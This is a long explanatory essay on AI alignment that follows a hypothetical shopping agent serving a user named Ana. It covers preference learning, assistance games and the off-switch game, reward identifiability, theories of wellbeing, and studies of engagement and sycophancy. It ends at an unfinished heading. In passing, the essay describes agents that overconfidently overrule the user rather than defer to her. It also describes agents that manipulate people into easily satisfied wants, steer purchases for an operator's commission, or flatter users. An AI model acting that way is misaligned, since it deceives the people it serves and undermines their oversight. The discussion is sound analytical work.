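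Maier and colleagues add that even a perfectly written objective wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour, because developers train models on a limited set of examples. A model trained to recognise insects in nature photographs may learn to look for leaves, and fail when an insect is sitting on something else. An agent trained on thousands of successful grocery orders could learn to get orders through the checkout rather than to feed people well, since the two usually go together.

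Step 3 of the argument requires the agent's choices to match Ana's goals. An agent that could describe her Sunday lunch perfectly but then ordered it ready-made would fail this requirement. Her written description therefore helps only to the extent that training has made the agent follow it, and she doesn't control that training.

### Whose goal the machine pursues

The company that trains the agent has its own goals. Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on others, and *socially aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

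The same system can fail at direct alignment or at social alignment, depending on what its operator wants. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system left out something he cared about. If he finds out and carries on anyway, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed.

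Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though they note that these could be different parties. In Ana's case, the company builds the agent and she gives it instructions. If the company earns a commission on each order, an agent that steers her towards larger orders serves the company and costs her money. An assistant supplied by her employer could similarly schedule calls on the Thursday evenings she wants to keep free. Direct alignment is therefore enough for step 3 only if Ana is the operator or the operator wants what she wants.

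The agent's actions also affect other people, such as Ana's son and the courier who carries the food up the stairs. Korinek and Balwit think a machine should give harm to others the same weight that society would, which can mean accepting some harm.

Writing down a goal for several people is harder than writing one for Ana, because their preferences may not combine into a single ranking. Suppose the family votes on dinner. Ana ranks peppers first, then pasta, then soup. Her son ranks pasta first, then soup, then peppers, and her mother ranks soup first, then peppers, then pasta. By two votes to one, the family prefers peppers to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to peppers. The philosopher Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of combining people's preferences avoids such difficulties, except letting one person decide everything.

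Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. People agree on many important comparisons even if they can't rank every option, and a system is socially aligned as long as it never contradicts what they agree on. Most people would agree, for example, that Ana's agent shouldn't lie to a shop to get a refund. They disagree about whether she should buy meat, so that choice can stay with her. A family could do the same by ruling out fish and leaving the rest to whoever is cooking.

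Society has mostly enforced such limits through rules for the people and companies that operate AI systems. Because operators may break the rules and their systems may not do what they intended, Korinek and Balwit also favour rules that apply to the systems directly. They point out that it is easier to check a lending algorithm for bias than the separate decisions of many loan officers. Similarly, an inspector could give a shopping agent the same request with and without a commission on offer and compare the baskets, without establishing what the company intended.

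## Learning what people want from what they choose and say

No description Ana writes will cover every choice the agent faces. The agent can settle some of the remaining choices by estimating her preferences from her purchases, ratings, corrections and answers. Researchers call this preference learning, and most of its methods rely on the same simple model of how people choose.

### From choices to numbers

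The model gives each option a number u, its utility, which is higher the more the person wants the option. People sometimes pick the option they want less, because they are distracted or misread a label, so the model predicts only how likely each choice is. The chance that Ana picks option A over option B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. β measures how reliably she picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never slips. When β(u_A − u_B) is 0, she picks A half the time. At 1 she picks it 73% of the time, at 2 it is 88%, and at 3 it is 95%. The model therefore expects most of her slips when the options are nearly equal, which is also when a slip costs her least.

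A program can learn a person's utilities by finding the values that make their actual choices most likely under the formula. Suppose β is 1 and Ana chose pasta over soup in seven of the last ten weeks. If she liked them equally, the chance of her making exactly those ten choices would be about 10 in 10,000. The chance would be 22 in 10,000 if pasta's utility were 0.85 higher than soup's, and 7 in 10,000 if it were 2 higher. The chance is highest at a difference of 0.85, so the program uses that as its estimate. If soup's utility is also 0.85 higher than lentils', the model predicts that Ana would choose pasta over lentils 85% of the time, even if nobody has ever offered her that pair.

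With more than two options, the chance of choosing each is proportional to exp(βu), which can mislead the program when some options are nearly identical. Suppose Ana buys crisps half the time and fruit the other half, and the shop adds a second, almost identical brand of crisps. The formula predicts that she will buy each of the three a third of the time. She would more likely keep buying fruit half the time and split the rest between the two brands. A program that fitted the formula to those purchases would wrongly conclude that she liked crisps less than before.

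Developers use the two-option formula to train language models from human feedback, in which raters compare candidate answers. As Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, developers first use these comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model. It gives each answer a score, so that the differences between scores predict which answers people pick. Unlike a list of utilities, it can score answers that nobody has compared. Developers then train the language model further to produce answers that score highly. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so optimising it too strongly leads to the problems of Goodhart's law.

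The reward model is usually fitted to many people's pooled choices, which hides disagreement and in effect treats the minority's taste as error. If 88% of raters always prefer short answers and 12% always prefer long ones, the fitted difference in reward is 2, the same as for a single rater who prefers short answers but picks the long one by mistake 12% of the time.

### Learning by watching, and learning together

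*Inverse reinforcement learning* applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. It looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. If Ana drives past the nearest supermarket every Saturday to reach a market ten minutes further away, the program infers that something about the market is worth at least ten minutes to her.

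*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that learns from someone's mornings that coffee is rewarding could seek coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. Second, someone doing a task efficiently is often a poor teacher. An agent watching Ana cook may never learn where the spare rice is, because she already knows and has no reason to show it.

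In what researchers now call an *assistance game*, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what happens and on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Because they share a reward, the machine has an incentive to learn θ and the human has an incentive to teach it.

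In their example, a person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

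Ana might similarly reject a dinner she could have put up with, so that the agent learns about the onions sooner. But if the agent assumes she is reacting only to that dinner, it will overestimate how much she dislikes the meal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers to expect this kind of teaching, because a person who knows a machine is learning from her has a reason to act differently.

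### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller version of the assistance game to study when a machine should let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or forbid it.

Suppose Ana's agent is deciding whether to buy a large box of frozen vegetables. Counting its price, the box would leave her either 10 euros better off or 10 euros worse off. The table shows the average result for an agent that is 60% sure she would benefit and for one that is 95% sure.

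| What the agent does | 60% sure | 95% sure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders without asking | 2 | 9 |
| Doesn't order | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and Ana always answers correctly | 6 | 9.5 |
| Asks, and Ana answers wrongly one time in five | 4 | 7.5 |

If Ana always answers correctly, asking is best in both columns, because she allows the order only when it helps her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be good or bad for that person. The advantage shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the person also makes mistakes, a confident machine does better on average by going ahead without asking, as in the bottom right of the table. This is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer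 the child an off switch. But if the agent is wrongly 95% sure about the vegetables, it will overrule Ana by the same reasoning when it most needs to ask her.

Benavoli and colleagues proved a related result for machines that learn a person's utility from her stated preferences. When she is only partly rational, the machine must track its uncertainty about her utility to stay under her supervision. Standard neural networks produce only a single best guess, which is not enough.

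The game leaves out the burden of interrupting people. If an interruption is as bad for Ana as losing one euro, the agent that is 60% sure should still ask her about the vegetables, but the one that is 95% sure should not. An agent can use the same comparison to choose between questions. For each question, it works out how well it could do after each possible answer, averages these results, and subtracts how well it would do without asking.

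Suppose there is an even chance that Ana's mother is coming on Sunday. Buying for three wastes 5 euros of food if her mother stays at home, and buying for two causes Ana embarrassment equivalent to losing 15 euros if her mother comes. Without asking, the agent should buy for three and lose 2.50 euros on average. Asking would avoid that loss, so the question is worth 2.50 euros, which is more than enough to justify interrupting Ana. Asking which of two equally good brands of rice Ana prefers is worth almost nothing, however unsure the agent is, because the answer would hardly change her lunch.

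These calculations become difficult when there are many possible goals. If Ana might like or dislike each of 200 products, she has about 10^60 possible sets of preferences. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier assistance games had around ten possible reward functions or fewer, and the paper scales the approach to about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods by which a human and a machine can learn, over many rounds, to earn about 63% of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and choosing a household's food may be much easier.

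### Three explanations for the same crisps

Even with more data, the agent may not be able to work out what Ana wants. Suppose her records show that she buys crisps 88% of the time when crisps and fruit cost the same. From this, the agent can infer only the product β(u_A − u_B), which is about 2. If utility is measured in euros, at least three explanations fit that value.

| Explanation | Value of crisps over fruit | β | Best buy at equal prices | Best buy if crisps cost 1 euro more |
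| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She likes crisps slightly more and chooses carefully | 0.50 | 4 | Crisps | Fruit |
| She likes crisps much more and chooses carelessly | 4.00 | 0.5 | Crisps | Crisps |
| She prefers fruit, but temptation adds 3 to the pull of crisps | −1.00 | 1 | Fruit | Fruit |

All three explanations predict the same purchases at equal prices but call for different shopping lists. A longer record would make the 88% estimate more accurate but would not show which explanation is right.

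Watching her choose at different prices would help. If crisps cost a euro more, the careful Ana would buy them only 12% of the time, the careless one 82% and the tempted one 73%. If the agent observes 73%, it can rule out the first two explanations, but an Ana with no temptation, whose liking for crisps is worth 2 euros and whose β is 1, would also buy them 73% of the time. No change in price can distinguish her from the tempted Ana, because the formula uses only the sum of liking and temptation.

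### What the theorems rule out

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited data of different kinds can reveal. If β is known and people's mistakes follow the formula exactly, comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that could actually happen.

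Mistakes are useful in this case because their frequency shows how much more a person values one option than another. If Ana never made mistakes, her choices would reveal only the order of her preferences. Suppose she always picks crisps over fruit and fruit over nuts. Utilities of 3, 2 and 0 would fit those choices, and so would 300, 2 and 0. The difference matters if a shop has crisps only half the time and otherwise sends nuts. With the first set of utilities, the agent should order fruit, because ordering crisps is worth only 1.5 on average. With the second, it should order crisps, because doing so is worth 150 on average. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the mistakes, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow that form perfectly.

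What the agent learns in one setting may also fail in another. Suppose a shop delivers late half the time, and Ana's choices show that an order from it is worth 2 to her on average. A punctual delivery could be worth 6 and a late one −2, or both could be worth 2. The difference doesn't matter until the shop starts delivering late nine times out of ten. An order is then worth −1.2 in the first case and still 2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data, a learned reward function can be almost completely wrong wherever the new setting works differently from the old one. The agent can reduce the problem by learning from several settings, such as Ana's choices between shops that differ in how often they are late.

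These results assume that the machine knows how people turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even a machine that could predict every purchase Ana will ever make could not rule out any reward function from her behaviour alone.

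Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and show that this preference doesn't help. One very simple explanation is that Ana wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. For any sensible account of her, there is also one of nearly the same length in which every want and every decision is reversed. In that account she hates good food but consistently chooses it, so an agent that believed it would get her the food she never buys.

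The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They also claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The reversed account is still enough to show that we can't identify what someone wants by choosing the simplest account.

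### What can break the tie

People routinely work out what others want, so they must rely on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these extra beliefs *normative assumptions*, which include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. Assuming that people mostly choose what they want is enough to rule out the theory that Ana hates good food. It doesn't settle the question of the crisps, because people do sometimes give in to temptation.

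For the crisps, the agent could compare purchases that Ana makes at different times. If she orders on Sunday evening for the whole week, temptation may have little effect. If it had none, the tempted Ana would order crisps only 27% of the time, while the Ana who really likes them would still order them 88% of the time. But somebody has to assume that her Sunday choices show what she wants better than her choices at the shelf. She may also be buying fruit on Sundays because she likes to think of herself as someone who eats it. Asking her has the same difficulty, since the agent has to decide how far to trust the answer. (Whether the fruit would also be better for her is a further question.)

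How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a strong poker hand and calling a confident bet from Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These explanations give her opposite goals, but someone who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's confidence could tell them apart. An agent can't see Ana's thoughts, but it may be able to see whether she checks the salt content before she buys.

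Language models may already have learned many of the necessary assumptions from their training text, in which people constantly explain each other's wants and lapses. A model trained on thousands of accounts of people regretting snacks will treat temptation as a possible explanation without anyone programming it to. This is probably the main reason current assistants don't draw absurd conclusions about their users. The model must still choose between two plausible explanations, and the one most common in its training text may not be the true one for Ana.

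A long history may help less than expected, as it did in *iPrefBench*. The standard assistance game also assumes that θ never changes, although children's tastes do. Once the agent has done most of the shopping for a year, much of the record will consist of its own choices that Ana didn't bother to change.

The agent can also influence the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. They show that a machine may even gain by manipulating people deliberately. If it thinks there is a small chance that a person's behaviour after the manipulation reflects what they really want, it can score well by steering them towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

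### Whether there is a complete ranking to learn

The discussion so far has assumed that Ana has utilities to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* challenges that assumption. It accepts that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale, but it gives several reasons not to treat this as a general account of what people want.

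People's mistakes follow patterns that the noisy-choice formula leaves out. For example, the way someone describes two options can change which one people choose, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. A reward that depends only on the present situation also can't represent preferences about a stretch of time, such as Ana's wish not to eat the same dinner twice in a week.

Preferences may also be *incomplete*, meaning that a person neither prefers one option to the other nor finds them equally good. Suppose Ana has to choose between a weekend with her mother and a course she has wanted to take for years. If she were indifferent, a 10-euro discount on the course would settle it. If the discount makes no difference, she may be unable to rank the options. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or ranked.

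The paper also argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often when they have to choose. Ana has some idea of what makes a good lunch for her mother, and she works out a preference when she sees what is available, rather than consulting a stored ranking of 400 cheeses. An agent that learned only which cheese she chose would have no basis for choosing at another shop. The paper therefore proposes that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people concerned would have to agree on, instead of maximising its user's preferences.

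Defenders of preference learning can answer part of this by improving the models. Researchers have extended the noisy-choice formula to language and built models that include particular biases. But a list of known biases may leave out important ones, and a machine that has to learn the biases together with the preferences faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

Benavoli and colleagues change the method to allow for incomplete preferences. Raters usually have to pick one of two answers, even when they can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the machine will model such a rater as irrational, because she may choose differently each time. Ana might choose weekends half the time and courses the other half, which the formula treats as indifference. The agent would then make the choice without asking her. As the vegetable example showed, a machine that models a person as unreliable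 also has less reason to defer to her. The revised method lets people keep several options, so Ana can reject one dinner without ranking the other two.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn the values behind preferences. They give each value its own reward function and each person a set of weights on those values. Suppose one basket scores 8 for health and 3 for cheapness, and another scores 4 and 8. If Ana gives health a weight of 0.7 and cheapness 0.3, the first basket wins by 6.5 to 5.2. If her neighbour's weights are the other way round, the second wins by 6.8 to 4.5. Their method learns both the scores and the weights from demonstrations and comparisons. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on route choice in a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

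This gives the agent reasons that it can apply at another shop and that Ana can inspect. It doesn't deal with incomplete preferences, because the weights combine the scores into a single number that ranks every basket. The weights can also be hard to learn when values are correlated. If the healthy basket is always the expensive one, buying the cheap basket could mean that Ana cares a lot about money or little about health.

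### When a suggestion is too hard to judge

If people form preferences by reacting to what they see, an agent can learn what they want by making suggestions. But a rejection is ambiguous too. Ana may turn down a new weekly menu because she dislikes it or because she has no time to read it.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this to the noisy-choice formula. In their model, the chance that a person accepts a suggestion depends on how much she would gain from it, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In one of their illustrations, the gain equals the size of the change and the penalty is half its square. Applied to Ana's menu, with size as the number of dinners the agent replaces, it gives these figures:

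| Dinners replaced | Gain minus penalty | Chance she accepts | Information about her penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 4.5 |

The last column gives a standard statistical measure of how much one answer reveals about how quickly large changes become too much for her. Tiny changes reveal little because she could judge them easily in any case, and huge ones because she will almost certainly reject them. The most informative suggestion is one she will probably turn down. Zhu and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, under mild conditions.

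They then tested an assistant that looks two suggestions ahead and considers what it would learn from each possible reply. In the main test, a simulated user had one of four possible goals, and the assistant had to help her reach it within five suggestions. When large changes were hard to judge, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. A similar assistant that also learned about the user but considered only the next suggestion succeeded in 21.5%. One that always suggested whatever it thought the user would value most never succeeded, while one that made random suggestions succeeded in 9.5%. An assistant that knew the user's goal and limits from the start succeeded in 99%.

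A second test, with only two suggestions, showed that the advantage came from planning around what the assistant would learn from the user's reply. The assistant always began with a modest suggestion that mainly served to reveal the user's goal, and it succeeded 81.5% of the time. A version that planned equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the reply succeeded 55.5% of the time. The benefit to the user differed much less, 4.73 against 4.54, because in this test the wrong goal was almost as good as the right one.

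The 51.5% comes from the setting that favoured the new assistant most. Its advantage disappeared when large changes were easy to judge, or when suggestions that suited everyone were already good enough. All the users were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the assistant's model assumed. Ana might stop reading the agent's suggestions after a few that were designed to be rejected, and the model includes no penalty for that.

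## Getting what one wants and being better off

Even an agent that had learned all of Ana's preferences might not be good for her. It would know how much she likes salted crisps and keep buying them. Step 4 of the argument is that tracking what people want is not enough when what they want differs from what is good for them. Philosophers disagree about what is good for a person, so whether step 4 holds could depend on the theory of wellbeing.

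### Pleasure, satisfied desire and a list of goods

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing as Derek Parfit did in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On *hedonistic* theories, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. On *desire-fulfilment* theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On *objective list* theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent.

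The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone connected to it would believe she was making friends or writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her head. If only pleasure mattered to her wellbeing, she should plug in for life. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do these things, not just feel as if they were doing them.

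Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they dislike drastic change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives outside it, about half preferred to stay connected. Contact with reality seems to matter less to people than Nozick assumed, though it still matters to many.

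Ana's agent could create a small version of the experience machine by reporting that her son had eaten his school lunch when he had actually given it away. She would enjoy her evenings more. If she never found out and the boy came to no harm, a hedonist would have to say that the reports made her life better.

A desire theorist can explain what is wrong with the reports. Ana wants her son to eat, not just to believe that he has. But a desire can also come true without the person knowing. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a serious illness, hoping that he recovers, and forgetting about him. Years later the stranger recovers. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's life go better. Desire theorists can exclude the case by counting only desires about one's own life, but Ana's desires about her son are partly about her own life as a parent, so the boundary isn't clear.

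Objective list theories have trouble with goods that a person doesn't care about. Suppose music is on the list, and Ana has tried the piano, understood why people like it and found it dull. An agent that spent her grocery savings on lessons would be giving her a supposed good that she neither wants nor enjoys. The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) objected that nothing can be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her at all even when she was rational and informed. Parfit suggested that the theories might each describe part of the truth, so that a good life consists of worthwhile activities that the person also wants and enjoys. On that view, Ana wouldn't benefit from the piano lessons, or from a pleasure that came from something worthless.

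| Theory | What Ana's agent would track | How it could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure | How she feels during and after meals, and over the years | It could please her with false reports |
| Satisfied desire | Whether the things she wants really happen, including those she can't check | It could serve wants that make no difference to her life |
| Objective list | Her health, her friendships, what she and her son learn | It could press on her goods that she doesn't care about |

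The three agents would put mostly the same things in the shopping basket, since people mostly want things that are pleasant and good for them. Each theory is also compatible with step 4. A hedonist expects people to want some things they won't enjoy, and a list theorist expects them to neglect some things that are good for them. Desire theorists rarely count every passing want, and many count only what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned clearly. Step 4 is false only if whatever someone wants at the moment is best for her, a view few philosophers hold.

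### How wants and wellbeing come apart

The full-information version of the desire theory would suit an agent's designers, because the agent could serve Ana's wellbeing just by working out what she would want if she knew more. This version can account for some of the cases where getting what one wants doesn't make one better off, but not all of them.

| Source of the gap | Example | Would full information close it? |
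| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Ana buys a soup without knowing how salty it is | Yes |
| Misprediction of feelings | She orders lentils for a month and is tired of them in a week | Yes, if the information includes how things will feel |
| Temptation | She knows about the salt and buys the crisps anyway | Only partly, since she already has the facts |
| Adaptation to deprivation | After years without a free evening, she no longer wants one | Often not |
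| Concern for others | She gives up sleep to cook for her mother | No, she might do so knowing everything |

*Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) found both misprediction and temptation in one experiment, which asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for the following week. Hungry workers chose unhealthy snacks more often, even for a time of day when they would probably be full. When the snacks arrived a week later, many workers who had chosen a healthy one changed their minds. A theorist can deal with temptation by asking what a calm and informed Ana would want the tempted Ana to have, but this moves further from anything the real Ana ever chooses.

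Adaptation is more difficult, because people who have learned to expect little may report few complaints and want few improvements. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, whom Sen thought more deprived. An agent that tracked Ana's wants could overlook such adaptation. If nine years of late calls have taught her not to want a free Thursday evening, it will fill the evening with batch cooking.

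Telling people the facts doesn't always undo this. A widow may know that others are healthier and still not think of better health as something for her to want. A theorist could require full information to include knowing what it is like to live other lives. But someone who had lived all those lives would be so different from Ana that that person's wants might be a poor guide to Ana's good, and no agent could work out what those wants were.

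Not every adapted want is defective. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has also adapted, and few people would say her new interest is worth less because of how it began. To decide which adapted wants to discount, the agent needs some view of what Ana is missing that doesn't come from her wants. Adaptation is therefore the best reason to think a machine might need a model of wellbeing as well as a model of goals.

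Concern for others raises a different problem. When Ana cooks for her mother instead of sleeping, she may be getting what she most wants and still be worse off. An agent that modelled only her wellbeing would try to prevent the sleepless night.

### When people choose what they expect to make them less happy

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) measured how often people would choose the option they expect to make them happier in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* Their 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each considered one or more imaginary choices, such as one between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 and allows 6 hours. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make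 them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, and the disagreements were mostly in one direction. Among the Denver patients, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% did the reverse. Among students who expected a difference between following their interests and a more practical career, 35% thought they would be happier following their interests but would choose the practical career, while 3% did the opposite. In all seven choices that involved money, it affected what people would choose more than how happy they expected to be. Students also chose between an apple and an orange as a check on the method, and their answers disagreed only 5% of the time, in no consistent direction.

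Poor forecasting can't explain these gaps, because respondents chose against their own forecasts. Temptation is also an unlikely explanation, since the job offers were hypothetical. Benjamin and colleagues found that expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choices, but that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped to explain them. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that such choices may not be mistakes.

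How to interpret the 12% depends on one's theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would say these people chose to be worse off, perhaps for someone else's sake. A desire theorist would say they wanted other things more than happiness and would be better off getting them. If Ana resembled the average respondent, an agent that always picked whatever she expected to make her happiest would go against about one in six of her choices. The proportion would probably be smaller for groceries, because the researchers mostly looked for choices with a real trade-off. They also studied imagined choices and expected happiness, so their results don't show how happy people would actually have been.

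### What people click on and what they approve of

Most software records what people watch, click on and rate, rather than asking what would make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a company that relies on such records to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a salad bowl would be safer, because guests are less likely to eat salad against their better judgment.

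In their model, someone using an online platform has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, her reflective side decides whether to stop. Only what the reflective side values counts as a benefit to her. The reflective side also decides whether she visits the platform, taking her impulsiveness into account.

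Suppose each video takes time worth 1 to her, and is worth 2 as long as she still wants to watch. After each video there is a one-in-four chance that she has had enough. She will then want four videos on average, for a total benefit of 4. But if each video also has a chance p of carrying her on by impulse, she will watch p/(1 − p) more on average after she has had enough, and each of those costs her 1 and gives her nothing. Her average benefit is therefore

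4 − p/(1 − p)

| Chance p that impulse carries her on | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

A platform that tried to maximise viewing would settle on 0.8, where she watches twice as much as she wants to and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can change only how compulsive its content is. If the platform instead made its videos more rewarding, so that she wanted to watch eight of them, she would again watch eight, but her benefit would be 8. The platform can't tell from the length of her visit which of these outcomes it has achieved.

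The platform in the model is meant to help its users, so all the harm comes from assuming that what they do is what they want. But the model also assumes that the reflective side is right. Someone who thinks Ana's pleasure in crisps counts as much as her resolutions about salt would reject that assumption, and no record of her behaviour could settle the disagreement.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what people engage with to what they say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each of 806 American users based on predicted engagement, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

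Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time there, yet it favoured angry tweets and ones hostile to the other political side. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what users said they wanted in general, but a bad one for political tweets.

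When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But the drop in hostility was mostly in tweets attacking the reader's own side, and people saw fewer tweets from the other side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, so a larger selection might have given a different result. Giving people what they ask for may not be good for them if they benefit from hearing from opponents.

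Ratings can mislead as well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. After eight exchanges, people whose AI endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the AI's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

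The study, published in *Science* in March 2026, had more than 2,400 participants across its experiments. They described the flattering AI as objective just as often as the other one, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), so they apparently didn't notice the flattery. When asked for advice, the 11 widely used models tested in the study endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did.

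Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered. They also couldn't check who had been at fault in the quarrels people recalled, and someone who had done nothing wrong might be better off not apologising. The results still show that a company can't rely on high ratings as a sign that its advice is good.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They had a Claude model rate each conversation's risk of leaving the user with false beliefs, or of making her moral judgements or personal decisions for her, for example by scripting her messages to a partner. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, each kind of risk was severe in fewer than one in 1,000. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% carried at least a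 moderate risk of some kind.

The researchers then looked at a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words or judgements in ways that didn't fit their own values. Some users in the December conversations regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

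The low ratings after regret are unsurprising, since Sharma and colleagues identified these cases partly by users' complaints. They also had no record of how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. In a further test, they used a reward model trained on people's preferences to pick the best of up to 32 answers to risky requests. Its picks were about as risky as the answers overall. Users' raw approval was higher for the risky conversations, but training on preferences may not make a model's answers much riskier.

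These studies are good evidence against treating clicks and ratings as a guide to wellbeing, but weaker evidence for giving a machine its own standard of what is good for people. Someone who regrets sending a message wanted something else all along, as did the Twitter users who were shown political tweets they didn't want, so a better model of their goals might have been enough. The users who unknowingly held false beliefs are closer to the case that step 4 depends on, but presumably they too would rather have known the truth.

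### The case against a machine that judges Ana's good

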